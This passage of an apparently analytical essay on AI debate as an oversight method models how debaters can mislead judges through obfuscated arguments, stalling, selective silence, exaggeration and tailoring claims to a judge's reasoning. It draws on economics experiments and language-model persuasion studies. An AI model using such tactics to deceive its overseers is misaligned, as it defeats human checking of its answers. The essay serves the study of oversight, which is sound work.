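A debater caught in a lie also has no reason to concede if only the final verdict counts, since a slim chance of winning is better than none. In the essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski proposes scoring every turn instead. A debater earns 1 point for an apparently decisive refutation, loses 2 if the opponent refutes it, and gets nothing for conceding.

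The penalty is larger than the prize so that lying in the hope of having the last word loses points on average. Suppose each turn has a 10% chance of being the last and the opponent will refute any lie. A dishonest reply earns 1 point and then has a 90% chance of losing 2, for an average loss of 0.8. With a penalty of only 1 point, it would gain 0.1 on average. Demski later conceded that he had given little reason to prefer his scheme to an ordinary zero-sum one. If a liar can always find another convincing reply, the judge cannot tell honest play from dishonest play under either scheme.

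### Confusing the judge

A trailing debater can also try to make the judge less precise, for example with a long, technical or disorganised argument. If the true side leads by 1 and its opponent cuts the judge's precision, λ, from 2 to 0.2, the true side's chance of winning falls from 0.88 to 0.55. To get the same result with λ still at 2, the opponent would have to cut the lead from 1 to 0.1. The advice to argue the same way before every judge therefore fails when arguments can affect precision as well as the lead.

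Random error in the verdict shrinks the gain from choosing the true answer from 0.38 to 0.05 in this example. It cannot make the gain negative unless honesty has some separate disadvantage, because even a judge who decides by coin toss gives each side a one-half chance of winning.

The limit disappears if a confused judge has a default verdict, because the errors can then favor one side. Suppose the false side confuses the judge in half of all debates, and the judge sides with the truth 88% of the time in the rest. If confused judges decide at random, p is 0.69. If they rule against whoever made the claim still in dispute, and the true side made it, p is 0.44 and the false answer becomes the better choice. With this default, the false side needs to confuse the judge in only about 43% of debates to bring p down to one half.

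Rewarding neither debater when the judge is confused creates a different problem, because it can discourage debaters from pointing out flaws that are hard to explain. In an argument that Demski quotes, Vojtěch Kovařík imagines a debater who notices such a flaw, a fatal one, in the opponent's proposal. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by five percentage points but carry a 10% risk of confusing the judge. The debater should speak up if confusion counts as a draw, but does better to stay silent if it means that both debaters lose.

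### Stalling and unstable debates

Default verdicts also give debaters a reason to stall. Kovařík and Carey construct questions on which a debater can raise an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. Suppose the debate is about whether a bridge is safe, and one debater truthfully reports a crack in a support. The judge's confidence in the bridge drops sharply, and the other debater must spend a turn showing that engineers have reinforced that support. If the judge had learned both facts at once, the verdict would not have changed. By raising one such problem after another, the first debater can use up all of the opponent's turns, leaving the judge to rely on a first impression. Stalling is even easier when a problem takes one turn to raise and several to answer.

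Some questions leave the judge unable to settle on a verdict even when neither debater stalls. In another of Kovařík and Carey's examples, the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of features have the value 1 (an "exclusive or"), and the debaters reveal one feature per turn. If each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a single hidden feature could still reverse the answer, however many the judge has seen. The perceived lead therefore stays at zero, and p is one half at any precision. Unless one debater has enough turns to reveal every relevant feature alone, both do best in Kovařík and Carey's model by putting the probability at 50%, which is never the true answer.

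If the switches are usually off, the judge is confident but keeps changing sides. Suppose each switch has a 1% chance of being on, and five are still hidden. A judge who reasons correctly is 95% sure that an even number of those five are on, and therefore equally sure of the answer. If a debater then reveals one that is on, the judge becomes even more confident of the opposite answer. When all the switches happen to be on, each new argument reverses the verdict, and whoever speaks last wins. The true answer then has no advantage if the speaking order is random, and if the same side always speaks last, the judge is biased towards that side.

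Designers can check for this kind of failure. Irving and colleagues suggest asking judges for their opinion after different statements. If each new statement still changes their minds at the end, debate isn't working. Kovařík and Carey suggest reversing the speaking order. If that changes the rewards a lot, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth. In their model, the worst error is at least half the largest possible effect of the order. For example, if the judge's final belief can differ by 0.6 depending on who speaks last, some optimal answer is wrong by at least 0.3.

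### Arguments too long to check

In the bridge debate, the honest debater knows how to answer. An obfuscated argument removes that advantage because neither debater can find its few wrong steps, so the honest one can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with the question of whether RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes, has any prime factors. The honest debater shows that a standard test classifies the number as composite and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of those claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without knowing roughly where a factor lies, and repeatedly answering such questions would amount to factoring the number. The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof,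 claiming that it must contain an error but that the error is hard to locate.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater might convince the judge that mistakes in the proof would be much easier to find. They were more worried about the physics questions in their experiments, because for every one it seemed possible to construct an obfuscated argument that a judge could not distinguish from an honest one. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

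Barnes and Christiano also describe a way to defend a false claim F in formal logic. The debater chooses a statement A that has about a 50% chance of being true, then argues that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of those two claims is false. Each can be split again using a new uncertain statement, which gives four claims, still with exactly one false. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 small claims, the leaf questions that the judge answers directly, and only one is false. A judge who checks ten at random has about a 1% chance of finding it, and would need to check 512 to have an even chance. They note that a judge who could make that many checks could instead have both debaters write out their whole arguments and check those.

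Honest arguments can be just as long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a calculation may be short in a form an AI system can follow but far too long to write out in steps a person can judge. In Barnes and Christiano's experiments, two honest arguments each reached about 30 questions with less than half of the argument written out. The debaters' answers to the leaf questions differed by at most about four percentage points, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

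When neither the honest argument nor the obfuscated one reveals a flaw, the judge has to treat them alike. Suppose the judge accepts such arguments with probability a. Then p, the probability of a correct verdict, is a when the argument is honest and 1 − a when it is obfuscated. These sum to one, so unless a is exactly one half, p is below one half in one of the two cases. A judge who usually accepts long arguments rewards obfuscation, while one who usually rejects them punishes honest debaters whose case happens to be long. Greater precision makes no difference, because the judge has no information that distinguishes the two cases.

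### Counting votes

Where the judge does have some ability to tell the cases apart, collecting several verdicts can strengthen a weak incentive. Suppose that judges vote independently, each with the same chance of being right, and that the majority decides:

| Chance that one vote is right | Majority of 9 | Majority of 101 | Majority of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.84 | over 0.99 |
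| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.16 | under 0.01 |

The expected margin between the two sides grows in proportion to the number of votes, while random fluctuations in the margin grow only with the square root of that number. With enough votes, the expected margin therefore outweighs the fluctuations, whichever side it favours. When p is 0.55, nine votes raise the gain from choosing the true answer from 0.05 to 0.12, which exceeds the honesty cost of 0.1 in the earlier example. When p is 0.45, extra votes make the wrong verdict more likely.

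Halving each vote's margin over 50% accuracy quadruples the number of votes required. For the majority to be right 95% of the time takes about 270 votes if each is right 55% of the time, and about 6,800 if each is right 51% of the time. A debater who can confuse the judges slightly more can therefore greatly increase the number of votes that oversight requires. The judges' errors may also be correlated, since a stalled debate or an obfuscated argument is likely to mislead them all in the same way.

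Majority voting also makes gambling more attractive, because it acts like an increase in precision. For the debater who trails by 2 before judges with a precision of 1, the gamble raises the chance of winning from 0.12 to 0.26 with one judge, and from under 0.01 to 0.25 with a majority vote of nine judges. The gain from gambling is almost twice as large with nine judges. Rewarding each debater with its share of the votes avoids this. The expected reward is then the same as with a single judge, and the training signal is less noisy, but the gain from choosing the true answer remains p − ½.

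## Judges who reason only a few steps ahead

Judges consider both what a debater says and why the debater is saying it. A judge who knows that both debaters want to win may discount their claims, and a debater who expects this may exaggerate to make up for it. Perfectly rational players would follow this reasoning to its end, but people usually stop after a step or two.

Level-k models describe players who reason only a limited number of steps about what others will do. The economists Rosemarie Nagel, Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson developed them in the 1990s. In a standard example, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players pick at random, so their average is about 50. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be at level 0 and picks 33. A level-2 player expects everyone else to pick 33 and picks 22. In the Nash equilibrium,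 everyone picks zero. Players above level 0 reason correctly, but from the mistaken belief that everyone else thinks exactly one step less than they do.

In the cognitive hierarchy model of Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong, players instead expect a mixture of all the levels below their own. The shares of players at each level usually follow a Poisson distribution, whose parameter τ is the average number of steps of reasoning. If τ is 1.5, level-1 players are one and a half times as common as level-0 players. A level-2 player therefore expects 40% of the others to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1, which makes the expected average 40 and the best pick 27.

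Games about messages need a different starting point. If level-0 senders chose messages at random, receivers would ignore them, and higher-level senders would have no reason to prefer one message over another. In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2003) therefore follow the economist Vincent Crawford in assuming that a level-0 sender tells the truth and a level-0 receiver believes it. A level-1 sender lies to exploit believers, and a level-1 receiver allows for that lie.

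### Three judges and the debater's best reply

Suppose a debater says that a calculation supports its answer. The debater knows whether this is true, but the judge does not. Ignore the opponent for now, and assume that debaters tell the truth when a lie would gain them nothing.

- A literal judge believes the claim.
- A suspicious judge expects debaters to take advantage of literal judges, and so ignores the claim.
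- A second-guessing judge expects debaters to know that suspicious judges will ignore them. Such debaters have no reason to lie, so this judge believes the claim again.

If the judge can check the calculation with a little effort, the literal judge sees no need to, while the suspicious judge checks. The second-guessing judge expects fear of a check to keep the debater honest, and so doesn't bother. The debater's best replies are then:

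| Judge | Nobody can check | The judge may check | Someone always checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | Claim support, true or not | Claim support, true or not | Claim support only if true |
| Suspicious | Tell the truth, since no claim has any effect | Claim support only if true | Claim support only if true |
| Second-guessing | Claim support, true or not | Claim support, true or not | Claim support only if true |

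When nobody can check a calculation, the judge cannot tell a real result from an invented one, as with obfuscated arguments. Whether the judge trusts or distrusts such results, a debater whose calculation supports its answer is no more persuasive than one who made the result up. Distrusting every such result removes the benefit of lying, but also the benefit of doing the calculation. So if the calculation takes any effort, inventing the result is the better choice with all three judges.

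The middle column shows that being able to check isn't enough either. Judges decide whether to check based on what they expect the debater to do, and one more step of reasoning can make them less careful. A protocol can avoid this by making the check automatic, for example by having software compare every quotation with its source.

### Lying to a mixed population

Real judges differ in how far ahead they think. Crawford modelled this in *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2003), which starts from the Allies' decision in 1944 to feint at Calais and land in Normandy. In the model, one player sends the other a message about what they intend to do before the two play a zero-sum game. As Cai and Wang describe it, some senders always tell the truth and others always lie, while some receivers always believe the message and others always believe the opposite. The remaining players are rational and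 take into account that they may be facing one of these types.

In a debate version, a debater defends a false answer with a proof in two halves, one of which contains a fatal mistake. The judge has time to read only one half and accepts the proof unless they find the mistake. The debater recommends a half to read. Believers follow the recommendation, inverters read the other half, and rational judges read whichever half is more likely to contain the mistake. All the debaters are rational and know how common each kind of judge is, but they cannot tell which kind they face.

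If 60% of judges are believers, 10% are inverters and 30% are rational, the debater does best by recommending the sound half, which wins 60% of the time. Rational judges see through this and always find the mistake, but there are too few of them to change the debater's strategy.

Now suppose that 40% are believers, 20% are inverters and 40% are rational. A debater who always recommended the sound half would win only 40% of the time and could do better by switching to the flawed half. If it always recommended the flawed half, rational judges would read that half, and the debater would fool only the inverters. In equilibrium, debaters recommend each half equally often, and rational judges follow the recommendation a quarter of the time, so half of all judges read each half. Every judge, including the believers, then finds the mistake half the time.

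Crawford's model has the same two kinds of outcome. In some cases rational players exploit naive ones without being fooled themselves, and in others the rational players' unpredictability protects everyone. Even that protection doesn't give the true answer an advantage in debate. In the example, the chance of a correct verdict, p, is 0.4 when believers are in the majority and 0.5 when they are not. The true answer would have the advantage if judges read both halves.

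### What people do with claims they cannot check

Cheap talk is economists' term for messages that cost nothing to send and that nobody can verify. Cai and Wang studied it with pairs of participants, most of them undergraduates, at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each pair, the sender saw a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent the receiver a number. The receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9. Receivers earned most when the action matched the secret number, and senders earned most when it was higher than the secret number by a gap that both players knew. With a gap of 4, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which the receiver ignores the message and chooses 5.

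The experimenters measured how closely messages tracked the secret numbers and how closely actions tracked the messages. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship:

| Gap | Secret number and message, equilibrium | Secret number and message, observed | Message and action, equilibrium | Message and action, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
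| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.54 |

As theory predicts, people communicated less when the gap between their interests was larger. But senders revealed more, and receivers trusted them more, than in equilibrium at every gap except the smallest. Many senders reported the secret number plus the gap. When the gap was 4 and the message was 5, 44% of the time the secret number was 1.

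This trust was expensive. With a gap of 4, receivers averaged 65.8 points per round, when they could have expected 71.6 by ignoring every message. Senders averaged 36.9, compared with 29.5 in equilibrium. Cai and Wang also calculated what each way of playing would earn against the people in one session:

| Sender's approach | Points | Receiver's approach | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth (level 0) | 22.8 | Believe the message (level 0) | 58.2 |
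| Add 4, up to the maximum (level 1) | 46.1 | Allow for the added 4 (level 1) | 71.9 |
| Always say 9 (level 2) | 48.7 | Always choose 5 (level 2) | 71.6 |
| Best reply to actual receivers | 50.3 | Best reply to actual senders | 76.6 |

A truthful sender would have earned less than half as much as the best liar, even though few receivers were completely credulous. Of the 32 people in that session, only three consistently believed the messages, three allowed for the exaggeration, eleven ignored the messages, nine came close to the best reply, and six fitted no type. Among senders, two told the truth, eight added the gap, ten always said 9, four played the best reply, and eight fitted no type.

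Participants played 31 rounds and saw the secret number after each one, yet their play did not clearly move towards equilibrium. Deference to an expert doesn't seem to explain the receivers' trust, because they were about as trusting in a separate session where the sender's information was random one time in ten. Cai and Wang mention an earlier experiment in which receivers did become less gullible, but it ran for 60 rounds, and participants saw a summary of everyone's play after each one. Someone who judges a few debates and is never told the right answers has much less to learn from.

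Eye tracking gives more evidence on why senders reveal so much. In *Pinocchio's Pupil*, Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2009) ran a similar game with secret numbers from 1 to 5 and a gap of 0, 1 or 2, and recorded where some of the senders looked. They classified 18% of senders as level 0, 25% as level 1, 25% as level 2, 18% as equilibrium players and 14% as sophisticated players who responded to what receivers actually did. Senders at levels 1 and 2 mostly looked at the payoffs they would need for their level of reasoning.

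Senders also spent about five times as long looking at the payoffs for the true number as at those for any other number, although the receiver didn't know which number was true. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that senders had trouble seeing the game from the receiver's side. The senders' pupils widened more when they told bigger lies, which suggests that lying was stressful or mentally demanding.

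Receivers benefited little from the senders' difficulties. They chose the wrong number 58.5% of the time with a gap of 1 and 77.9% with a gap of 2, barely better than the 60% and 80% that equilibrium play would produce. A statistical model that used the messages and the senders' eye movements was wrong less than 40% of the time. The senders did not know that anyone would use their gaze this way, and might have learned to disguise it if they had.

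*Why Lying Pays* (Kawagoe and Takizawa, 2005) reports an experiment in which senders were equally likely to be type A or type B. Type A senders wanted receivers to recognise their type, and type B senders wanted to hide theirs. Receivers could bet on either type or play safe. A correct bet paid 4, a wrong one paid 1, and playing safe paid 3, so a bet made sense only if the receiver was more than two-thirds sure.

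Senders of type B claimed to be type A in 54 of 78 cases. Of the senders who said "A", only 54% were telling the truth, so believing them was worth 2.6 points on average, less than the 3 points from the safe choice. About a third of receivers believed them anyway. In a session where everyone played both roles, four of the thirteen participants usually hid their type as senders but still tended to believe other people's messages.

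Communication researchers call this tendency truth bias. It can be rational when enough senders are honest. Kawagoe and Takizawa (2009) report that truth bias can survive in equilibrium even among sophisticated players who know that the population includes naive ones.

The broad pattern has held up well. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* describes 25 years of experiments in which senders reveal too much and exaggerate naively by adding some amount to the truth. The complexity of the game also matters. *Cheap Talk Games* reports a replication in Taiwan of Wang and colleagues' study, which found similar results with five possible numbers but behaviour closer to equilibrium with three. Debates have far more possible claims than either version, and they take place in words, so a judge cannot correct an exaggeration by subtracting a constant.

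### Reading silence

A debater can leave things out even if someone checks every claim. Suppose a debater has a test result from 1 to 5, with each score equally likely. It can show the result or say nothing, but cannot falsify the result. It tries to get the judge to rate its case as highly as possible, and says nothing if showing the result would not raise the rating.

A judge who reads silence naively assumes an average result of 3. The debater then shows only a 4 or a 5. A judge who foresees this knows that silence means 1, 2 or 3, and rates it at 2. Each further step of reasoning lowers the rating:

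| Judge's steps of reasoning | Judge's rating of silence | Results the debater withholds | Average of those results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1, 2 and 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Economists call this process unravelling. By the end, the judge can learn as much from a debater's silence as from what the debater says. To a naive judge, though, a false case that scored 1 looks as strong as a true case that scored 3, even though nobody has said anything untrue. Finer scales require more reasoning. With scores from 1 to 9, a judge needs four steps instead of three to reach the bottom of the scale.

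Laboratory results are mixed. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders disclosed favourable information and withheld less favourable information. Without repeated feedback, receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld. Senders predicted receivers' responses accurately on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those predictions. People who were only moderately good at strategic reasoning could therefore find and exploit this weakness in their audience.

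Li and Schipper (2020) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Strategic Reasoning in Persuasion Games*. Senders in their experiment had to be truthful but could be vague, for example about a product's quality, and most behaviour was consistent with fairly high levels of reasoning. Unraveling can also fail because of the sender. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025) note in *Information Unraveling and Limited Depth of Reasoning* that earlier experimenters had attributed such failures to senders who did not think far enough ahead to see that they should disclose.

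A judge could skip the reasoning and assume the worst about anything a debater leaves out. This works only if the debater had time to include the omitted point. In Kovařík and Carey's example of a machine with N + 1 working parts, the honest debater has time to show only N of them. A judge who assumes the worst about the last part will decide the machine is broken.

### Which model fits best

Level-k and quantal response explain surprising behaviour in different ways. Level-k players have wrong beliefs but respond to them perfectly, while quantal response players have correct beliefs but respond with random errors. Cai and Wang compared both with what people did when the gap was 4. They also tried an equilibrium based on Crawford's mixture of naive and rational players:

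| | Observed | Babbling equilibrium | Levels plus random play | Quantal response | Crawford's mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret number and message (correlation) | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Message and action (correlation) | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Secret number and action (correlation) | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Sender's average points | 37.4 | 29.5 | 35.8 | 23.5 | 50.2 |
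| Receiver's average points | 65.7 | 71.6 | 67.9 | 66.3 | 79.8 |

Levels plus random play comes closest overall, but this result depends on assuming that the participants who fitted no level, about a quarter of the total, acted as level 0 half the time and at random otherwise. When Cai and Wang assumed a mixture of levels 0 and 1 instead, the model predicted far too much communication. Crawford's mixture has the same problem because it does not include random error.

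Quantal response also needed an added assumption. A numerical search for the equilibrium settles on babbling if it starts with senders who choose messages at random, so Cai and Wang started it with senders who tell the truth, a starting point taken from level-k. Kawagoe and Takizawa argue that in their own games quantal response predicts babbling at every level of precision above zero, because no message is worth more to the sender than any other. They found that level-k explained the truthful and trusting play better than the standard refinements of equilibrium did.

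Outside communication games, level-k has a weaker record. Goeree and García-Pola paid 141 people to predict their opponents' choices in thirteen games, and only 3.7% of the predictions matched any level. The share ranged from zero in several games to 22% in one. The test is demanding because the model requires level-1 players to consider every option equally likely and higher-level players to be certain of one. The games also had no messages, so the model started from random play rather than honesty. Still, the result makes it hard to take level-k as a literal description of what people believe. The model's predictions about choices also failed statistical tests in most of the games.

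A good fit can mislead here for the same reason it can with quantal response. If level-1 players choose A and level-2 players choose B, some mixture of the two will match any split between A and B. Goeree and García-Pola favour their own theory, in which people's beliefs can be wrong in detail as long as they lead to the right choice. About 78% of the predictions they collected met that standard.

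Hybrid models combine limited reasoning with random error. One such model, with two steps of reasoning, scored 96% in the large study by Zhu and colleagues. Letting the number of steps vary between games, as well as the noise, raised the score only to 97%. Varying the noise in people's own choices helped more than varying how noisy they expected others to be. In these games, then, difficulty mainly affected how reliably people acted on their reasoning, and had much less effect on how many steps they took.

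Unlike any debate judge, these players had complete information about simple payoff tables. Shapiro, Shi and Zillante (2009) found that level-k predicted behaviour much less well once players had private information. A hybrid is therefore the most sensible starting point for modelling a judge, but modellers can't look up a judge's level and assume it holds across debates.

### Debaters who know the judge better than the judge knows them

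A debater needs to think only one step further than the judge. A debater who prepares for a suspicious judge and meets a literal one has wasted its effort, so knowing the judge's level of reasoning is more useful than reasoning as deeply as possible. Training can teach the debater this level even if it never reasons explicitly about the judge, because arguments that persuade the judge earn more reward.

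In the example of the two-part proof, the debater knew only how common each kind of judge was. Suppose it can now tell which kind it is facing. It recommends the sound half to believers and the flawed half to inverters, and wins every time. Against rational judges it still wins half the time, because they can choose a half at random. The results for the false side are:

| Judges | Wins if the debater knows only the mixture | Wins if the debater recognises each judge |
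|---|---|---|
| 60% believers, 10% inverters, 30% rational | 60% | 85% |
| 40% believers, 20% inverters, 40% rational | 50% | 80% |

When a debater can recognise individual judges, the rational judges no longer protect the others. The debater can also mislead a judge by telling the truth, as when it accurately tells an inverter to read the flawed half.

Human habits of trust may also suit human speakers better than AI debaters. Against Cai and Wang's human senders, a receiver who believed everything would have averaged 58 points. If every sender had used the best reply to the experiment's receivers, saying 7 when the secret number was 1 and 9 otherwise, the believer's average would have dropped to about 42. Some human senders told the truth when lying would have earned them more points, perhaps because they found lying difficult or unpleasant. A debater trained only to win has no such reason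 to avoid lying.

There is some experimental evidence that practice against realistic judges makes AI systems more persuasive. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) built simulated courts from historical London criminal trials and trained small language models to act as the prosecution. Some models practised only on courts that updated their beliefs ideally, and others on courts with a variety of human-like biases. The models that practised on the varied courts shifted beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more, even when they were persuading a different AI system, GPT-5-mini. The gain is modest and the targets were language models rather than people, but the training needed no data from the judge being persuaded.

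The judge's best defence is a rule that doesn't depend on guessing the debater's thinking. A judge who reads a randomly chosen tenth of a proof has a 10% chance of finding a single fatal mistake, however well the debater understands the judge. That chance is a weak deterrent by itself. If an undetected lie earns 1 point and conceding earns nothing, the penalty for a detected lie must exceed 9 points to make lying worse than conceding.

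## Whether a second debater protects a weak judge

A judge who reads a random tenth of a proof will usually miss a single fatal mistake, but an opponent who knows where the mistake is can point it out. How much this helps depends on how much the judge would lose by listening to only one persuader.

### What a lone persuader can achieve

The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced Bayesian persuasion, the standard model of a lone persuader, in 2011. As Cheng and You (2025) describe it in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, the persuader first commits publicly to a plan for what to reveal in each possible situation. Chance then picks the situation, and the receiver sees the resulting message, updates their beliefs correctly given the plan, and chooses the best action.

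In the usual example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Thirty percent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run but has to report its result. The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation and convicts 30% of defendants if the investigation is perfectly accurate.

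The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. If 30 out of 100 defendants are guilty, it incriminates those 30 and 30 of the innocent. A judge who sees incriminating evidence therefore thinks guilt is 50% likely and convicts, so the conviction rate is 60%. Although the judge reasons perfectly, the verdict is right 70% of the time, the same as if the judge had acquitted everyone.

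A trained AI system is committed in a similar way. Collina and colleagues point out that developers fix its weights when they release it, so users can learn how it tends to behave. Cheng and You showed that language models can also learn to persuade. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to change the stance of a second model with fixed weights. The small model became about as persuasive as much larger ones, and its skill carried over to persuading other models.

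### Why a noisy judge sees better evidence

Now suppose the judge follows the logit rule with a precision of 10. If a correct verdict is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and the judge thinks guilt has probability μ, then convicting is worth 2μ − 1 more than acquitting. The old investigation leaves μ at 0.5, where this judge convicts half the time, so the conviction rate drops from 60% to 30%.

The prosecutor can do better by incriminating fewer innocent people, which makes the evidence stronger but rarer. Incriminating evidence that raises the judge's belief to μ can appear in at most 0.3/μ of all cases. Ignoring the tiny chance that the judge convicts someone whom the evidence clears, the conviction rate is:

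(0.3 / μ) × 1 / (1 + exp(−10(2μ − 1)))

This is highest when μ is about 0.62. Incriminating evidence then appears in 48% of cases, the judge convicts in 92% of those, and the overall conviction rate is 44%. The same calculation for other levels of precision, this time including mistaken convictions of people the evidence clears, gives:

| Judge's precision | Belief after incriminating evidence | Conviction rate | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts if the judge learns the truth |
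|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.50 | 60% | 70% | 100% |
| 50 | 0.54 | 55% | 74% | over 99% |
| 10 | 0.62 | 44% | 81% | over 99% |
| 5 | 0.68 | 38% | 83% | 99% |
| 2 | 0.73 | 36% | 76% | 88% |

The perfectly rational judge has the lowest accuracy in the table because the prosecutor can give that judge just enough evidence to reach the threshold, whereas a noisy judge needs evidence that exceeds it by some margin. The noisy judge loses this advantage if the prosecutor doesn't know about the noise and keeps the original investigation. A judge with a precision of 10 is then right only 70% of the time.

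Feng and colleagues proved the general pattern for receivers who choose between two actions. If the persuader's payoff depends only on the receiver's action, an optimal plan is to send one message for the most favourable cases and some less favourable ones, and to reveal each remaining case. The less precise the receiver is, the fewer cases share that message, so the receiver learns more.

Noise also changes how a persuader should treat cases it expects to lose. Suppose a prosecutor has many such cases, half with a 45% chance of guilt and half with a 5% chance. A rational judge acquits in all of them, however the prosecutor describes them. If the prosecutor reveals which group each case belongs to, a judge with a precision of 10 convicts in 27% of the first group and almost none of the second, or about 13% overall. If the prosecutor sends the same message for both groups, the judge thinks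 guilt is 25% likely in every case and convicts in less than 1% of them. Feng and colleagues show that combining cases this way can make the persuader do worse by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of possible situations.

Their results are much weaker when the persuader's payoff also depends on the truth. Plans of the kind described above are no longer always optimal, and the best of them can fall short by a similar factor. One of their examples has two equally likely situations, and the receiver would be better off not acting in either. The persuader gains only if the receiver mistakenly acts in the situation where acting is worse, so the best way to disguise that situation is very sensitive to the receiver's precision. When there are only two situations and the receiver's precision is high enough, knowing that precision to within a factor of K does allow a guarantee, which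 weakens in proportion to K.

If a debater is rewarded only for winning, its payoff doesn't depend on the truth. Penalising it for exposed lies can deter lying, but this makes its payoff depend on the truth as well as the verdict. Feng and colleagues' simpler results therefore no longer describe its best strategy.

### Adding an opponent

If the prosecutor faces a defence lawyer who wants an acquittal and can run a separate investigation, either lawyer can secure a 30% conviction rate from a rational judge by revealing everything. Neither will accept a worse rate, so the rate is 30% in every equilibrium. In one of these equilibria, both lawyers reveal everything, since neither can hide what the other shows. The rational judge is then always right, compared with 70% of the time when the prosecutor is alone. For a judge with a precision of 2, accuracy rises from 76% to 88%, and the remaining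 errors occur even though the judge has all the evidence.

A second debater protects the judge only if the debaters take account of each other. Collina and colleagues give an example with a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, in which two-thirds of defendants are guilty. Each lawyer wants to win, but values winning twice as much when the verdict is correct. If each prepares a case as though the other did not exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would already convict. The defence presents all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones in the same way. Each defendant in this group is 50% likely to be guilty, and the judge acquits because ties go to the defence. Even after hearing both sides, the judge is right two-thirds of the time, no more often than by convicting everyone. When the lawyers respond to each other, the judge learns the best verdict in every equilibrium.

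These judges know how each lawyer decides what to reveal, which is a lot to expect of a person. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts argued in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) that competition can remove the decision-maker's need for strategic skill and prior knowledge of the relevant facts if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if the decision-maker is trying to advance the parties' welfare. In other settings, competition is enough only if the decision-maker is also a sophisticated sceptic.

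The earlier example of a hidden test result shows why. A naive judge reads silence as a 3 on the scale from 1 to 5, so a debater working alone gains by hiding a 1 or a 2. If an opponent who wants a low rating has the same result, the opponent shows every 1 and 2, and the first debater shows every 4 and 5. Only a 3 stays hidden, and the judge already assumes a 3, so the judge rates every result correctly without any strategic reasoning.

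The same logic applies to a longer debate. If the judge is about to choose the false answer because a fact is missing, the debater defending the true answer gains by supplying it. A mistaken verdict can therefore stand only if that debater cannot supply the fact or the judge would still be wrong after seeing everything.

Some laboratory evidence supports this. In an experiment with verifiable information, competition between senders improved disclosure and left receivers better off. Receivers' guesses about undisclosed information did not change significantly, so competition seems to have helped them without making them more sophisticated.

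### Can the judge verify the evidence?

In the test example, a debater can withhold a result but can't invent one. If both debaters could lie and nobody could check, one would claim a 5 and the other a 1 whatever the result was. The judge would learn nothing from their claims and would have to guess.

When lying carries a penalty, economic models with opposed senders have some equilibria in which the decision-maker always learns the truth. But these equilibria require the decision-maker to interpret an unexpected report as a sender deliberately harming its own interests. More natural beliefs rule them out, and in the remaining equilibria senders reveal only part of the truth and sometimes mislead the decision-maker.

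Most real debates mix evidence the judge can check with claims the judge cannot. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) studied this mixture with one AI system as sender and another as receiver. The receiver could check some claims, within a limited budget, and the sender was penalised if a perfectly reliable check contradicted it. Five leading models played both roles in simulated recruitment, insurance claims and used-car sales. As claims became easier or harder to verify, senders shifted between inventing checkable facts, exaggerating uncheckable ones and leaving things out. Models that did well as senders often did worse as receivers.

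In one of Mahmud and colleagues' illustrations, an insurance claim includes a genuine lab test and a strong story about symptoms but omits the patient's risk factors. The screening system checks part of the claim and notices the omission, but draws the wrong conclusion from it and assesses the claim too favourably. A rival with access to the file could name the missing risk factors, but the game has no rival, so it does not test how well that would work.

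An opponent can also help a judge who can check only part of a long proof by pointing to the flawed line. If the proof is sound, any line the opponent points to will pass the check. This works as long as the judge can tell a good line from a bad one.

### Are the debaters really opposed?

Because the reward is zero-sum, the debaters are more reliably opposed than most interested parties. Two companies that share a technology may both prefer to hide a defect in it, but within a single debate, anything that lowers one debater's chance of winning raises the other's.

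However, debaters choose their own answers, so both can give the same false one, leaving nobody to defend the truth. In the two-answer game, this happens when p is below one half. An opponent willing to defend the truth may raise p by supplying missing facts. If p is still below one half, training removes the opponent the argument relies on.

### Do both sides know the facts?

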